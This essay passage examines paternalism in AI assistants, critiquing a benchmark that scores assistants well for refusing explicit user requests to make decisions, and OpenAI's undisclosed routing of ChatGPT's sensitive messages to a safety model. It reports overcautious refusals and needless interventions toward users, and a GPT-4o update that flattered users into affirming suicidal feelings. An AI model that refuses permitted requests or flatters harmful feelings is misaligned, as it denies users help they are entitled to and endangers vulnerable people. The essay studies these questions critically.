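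In another test, each model had to guess, before replying to a message, whether the user wanted a fast answer, a lasting understanding, or the chance to work the matter out alone. Three large commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, guessed "fast answer" for 49% to 58% of messages, while four small models that anyone can download did so for 8% or fewer. The messages were the same, so at least one group must have been wrong about many users. Nobody asked the users what they wanted, so the test can't show which.

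### Tests that reward refusing

Researchers can also test whether assistants leave people in charge of their own lives. In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future by acting. They had an AI model write 3,000 messages from imaginary users, 500 for each of six kinds of behaviour, and sent them to 20 assistants. Another AI model scored each reply.

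| Behaviour | What the imaginary user writes | What scores well | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request that leaves out something crucial | Asking for it | 12.8% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A choice between money and an odd value, such as a liking for palindromic numbers | Accepting the odd value | 41.6% |
| Correct misinformation | A dense paragraph with one false claim | Pointing out the mistake unasked | 30.7% |
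| Defer important decisions | A plea to make a major life decision | Leaving the decision to the user | 38.7% |
| Encourage learning | A study question, with a request not to give the answer away | Guiding the user towards the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the AI become, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | Declining and explaining why | 37.2% |

Asking questions and correcting mistakes don't override the user. Accepting a user's odd values and helping a student without giving the answer both follow the user's instructions. But assistants score best on the tests of decisions and relationships when they act for the user's own good by refusing an explicit request.

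The conflict is sharpest in the tests on decisions. In early trials the models consistently declined to decide, so Sturgeon and colleagues added reasons why the assistant should, such as the user's stress. An assistant therefore gets full marks for refusing to decide for someone who has explained why they don't want to choose. Sunstein would call the refusal paternalistic if the assistant refused because it thinks choosing is good for people. Sturgeon and colleagues defend the refusal partly by arguing that the assistant knows too little about the user's situation. That is a fair reason not to tell a stranger to quit her job, but it is weaker when the assistant has years of the user's messages. Such an assistant could recommend a choice and say how sure it is, which gives the user what she asked for and leaves the decision with her.

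They admit that some users might prefer assistants with low scores, and that one could reasonably argue that agreeing to a relationship serves a user's agency better than declining it. The ratings they collected suggest that such judgments are contested. The 468 people who scored a sample of the replies agreed with one another at only 0.32 on a scale like kappa, where 0 is chance. The AI grader agreed with their average at 0.58, but that average hides how much the raters disagreed.

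Anthropic's models did best overall. They scored highest on leaving decisions to the user, at 60.7%, and lowest on accepting unusual values, at 23.3%. A model that favoured a conventional idea of what is good for people would produce both results, because it would discourage them from letting a chatbot make their decisions and from unusual choices such as giving up money for palindromes. An assistant could therefore score well on most of the tests and still be fairly paternalistic.

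The 20 models date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since replaced most of them. The tests by Cheng and colleagues included more recent models and give little reason to think that assistants have become more likely to leave judgments to users. The large, recent commercial models settled users' questions for them more often than the small downloadable ones.

### When ChatGPT changed the model

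In one documented case, OpenAI set aside what ChatGPT users had chosen, for the sake of their welfare. In spring 2025, according to The Decoder, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that it affirmed users' destructive feelings, including suicidal ones, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* reports that OpenAI was also facing lawsuits, including over claims that ChatGPT had offered to help a teenager write a suicide note.

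OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that when the system detected something like acute distress, it would send the conversation to a *reasoning model*, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models take longer to work through a reply and follow safety rules more consistently.

Users noticed in late September that ChatGPT was switching some of their messages to a different model. One of them traced messages to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI hadn't documented (Lex, 2025, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*). The Decoder reported that harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's persona. Users complained that ChatGPT didn't tell them when it switched, that OpenAI was blurring the line between protecting children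 and restricting adults, and that the switching felt patronizing.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on 28 September in a post that Willison (2025) reprinted. He said the system switched models one message at a time and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when asked. He said the switching applied to "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than the acute distress in the original announcement. For example, someone grieving for a dog might discuss a sensitive topic without being in danger.

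Switching models for a person in acute distress looks like soft paternalism, since distress can stop people from choosing well. But they may have chosen the model weeks earlier, when they were calm. OpenAI could answer, plausibly, that few people pick a chatbot with a crisis in mind. Sharma and colleagues also think that in an acute crisis, a user's immediate safety should come before their empowerment. These arguments don't justify switching models for someone who is merely sad.

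Disclosing a switch only on request is more transparent than concealing it, but less transparent than refusing openly. ChatGPT disclosed the switch when asked, but users had to suspect it before they could ask. A short notice with each switched reply would have addressed much of the complaint.

A detector would also raise many false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in about one Claude conversation in 300. If the rate is the same for ChatGPT, a detector that is right 99% of the time would be wrong about three quarters of the conversations it flagged, for the same reason that most flags on Marco's orders would be wrong. That may be acceptable when a false alarm only leads to a stiffer reply and a missed case may lead to a death. It is much harder to justify if the company also hides the switch, because people it has misjudged can't tell it about the mistake.

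OpenAI changed the system within days. According to its *Model Release Notes*, from 3 October it sent sensitive messages from people using automatic selection or a non-reasoning model to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which replied faster. ChatGPT would still name the model only when asked. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that the update, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, had cut replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. This is a large improvement by OpenAI's standard, but the figures don't measure whether people were glad to have their messages redirected.

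The release notes up to August 2026 include no announcement that the routing has ended. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described further updates to detect risk that builds up gradually. OpenAI has added more guidance on users' well-being to its Model Spec since the version that set out to avoid paternalism, and Anthropic likewise asks for care without paternalism in its constitution. In January 2026, OpenAI said it was working on "overly cautious or preachy responses" and on a version of ChatGPT that treats "adults like adults".

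OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the people who objected most can no longer choose it. The Decoder reported the company's explanation that only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day. According to Fortune (2026), some of them complained that the newer models' guardrails discouraged the relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. OpenAI now lets users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. Withdrawing a model for lack of demand isn't paternalistic, and it doesn't require the company to override anyone who would have chosen it.
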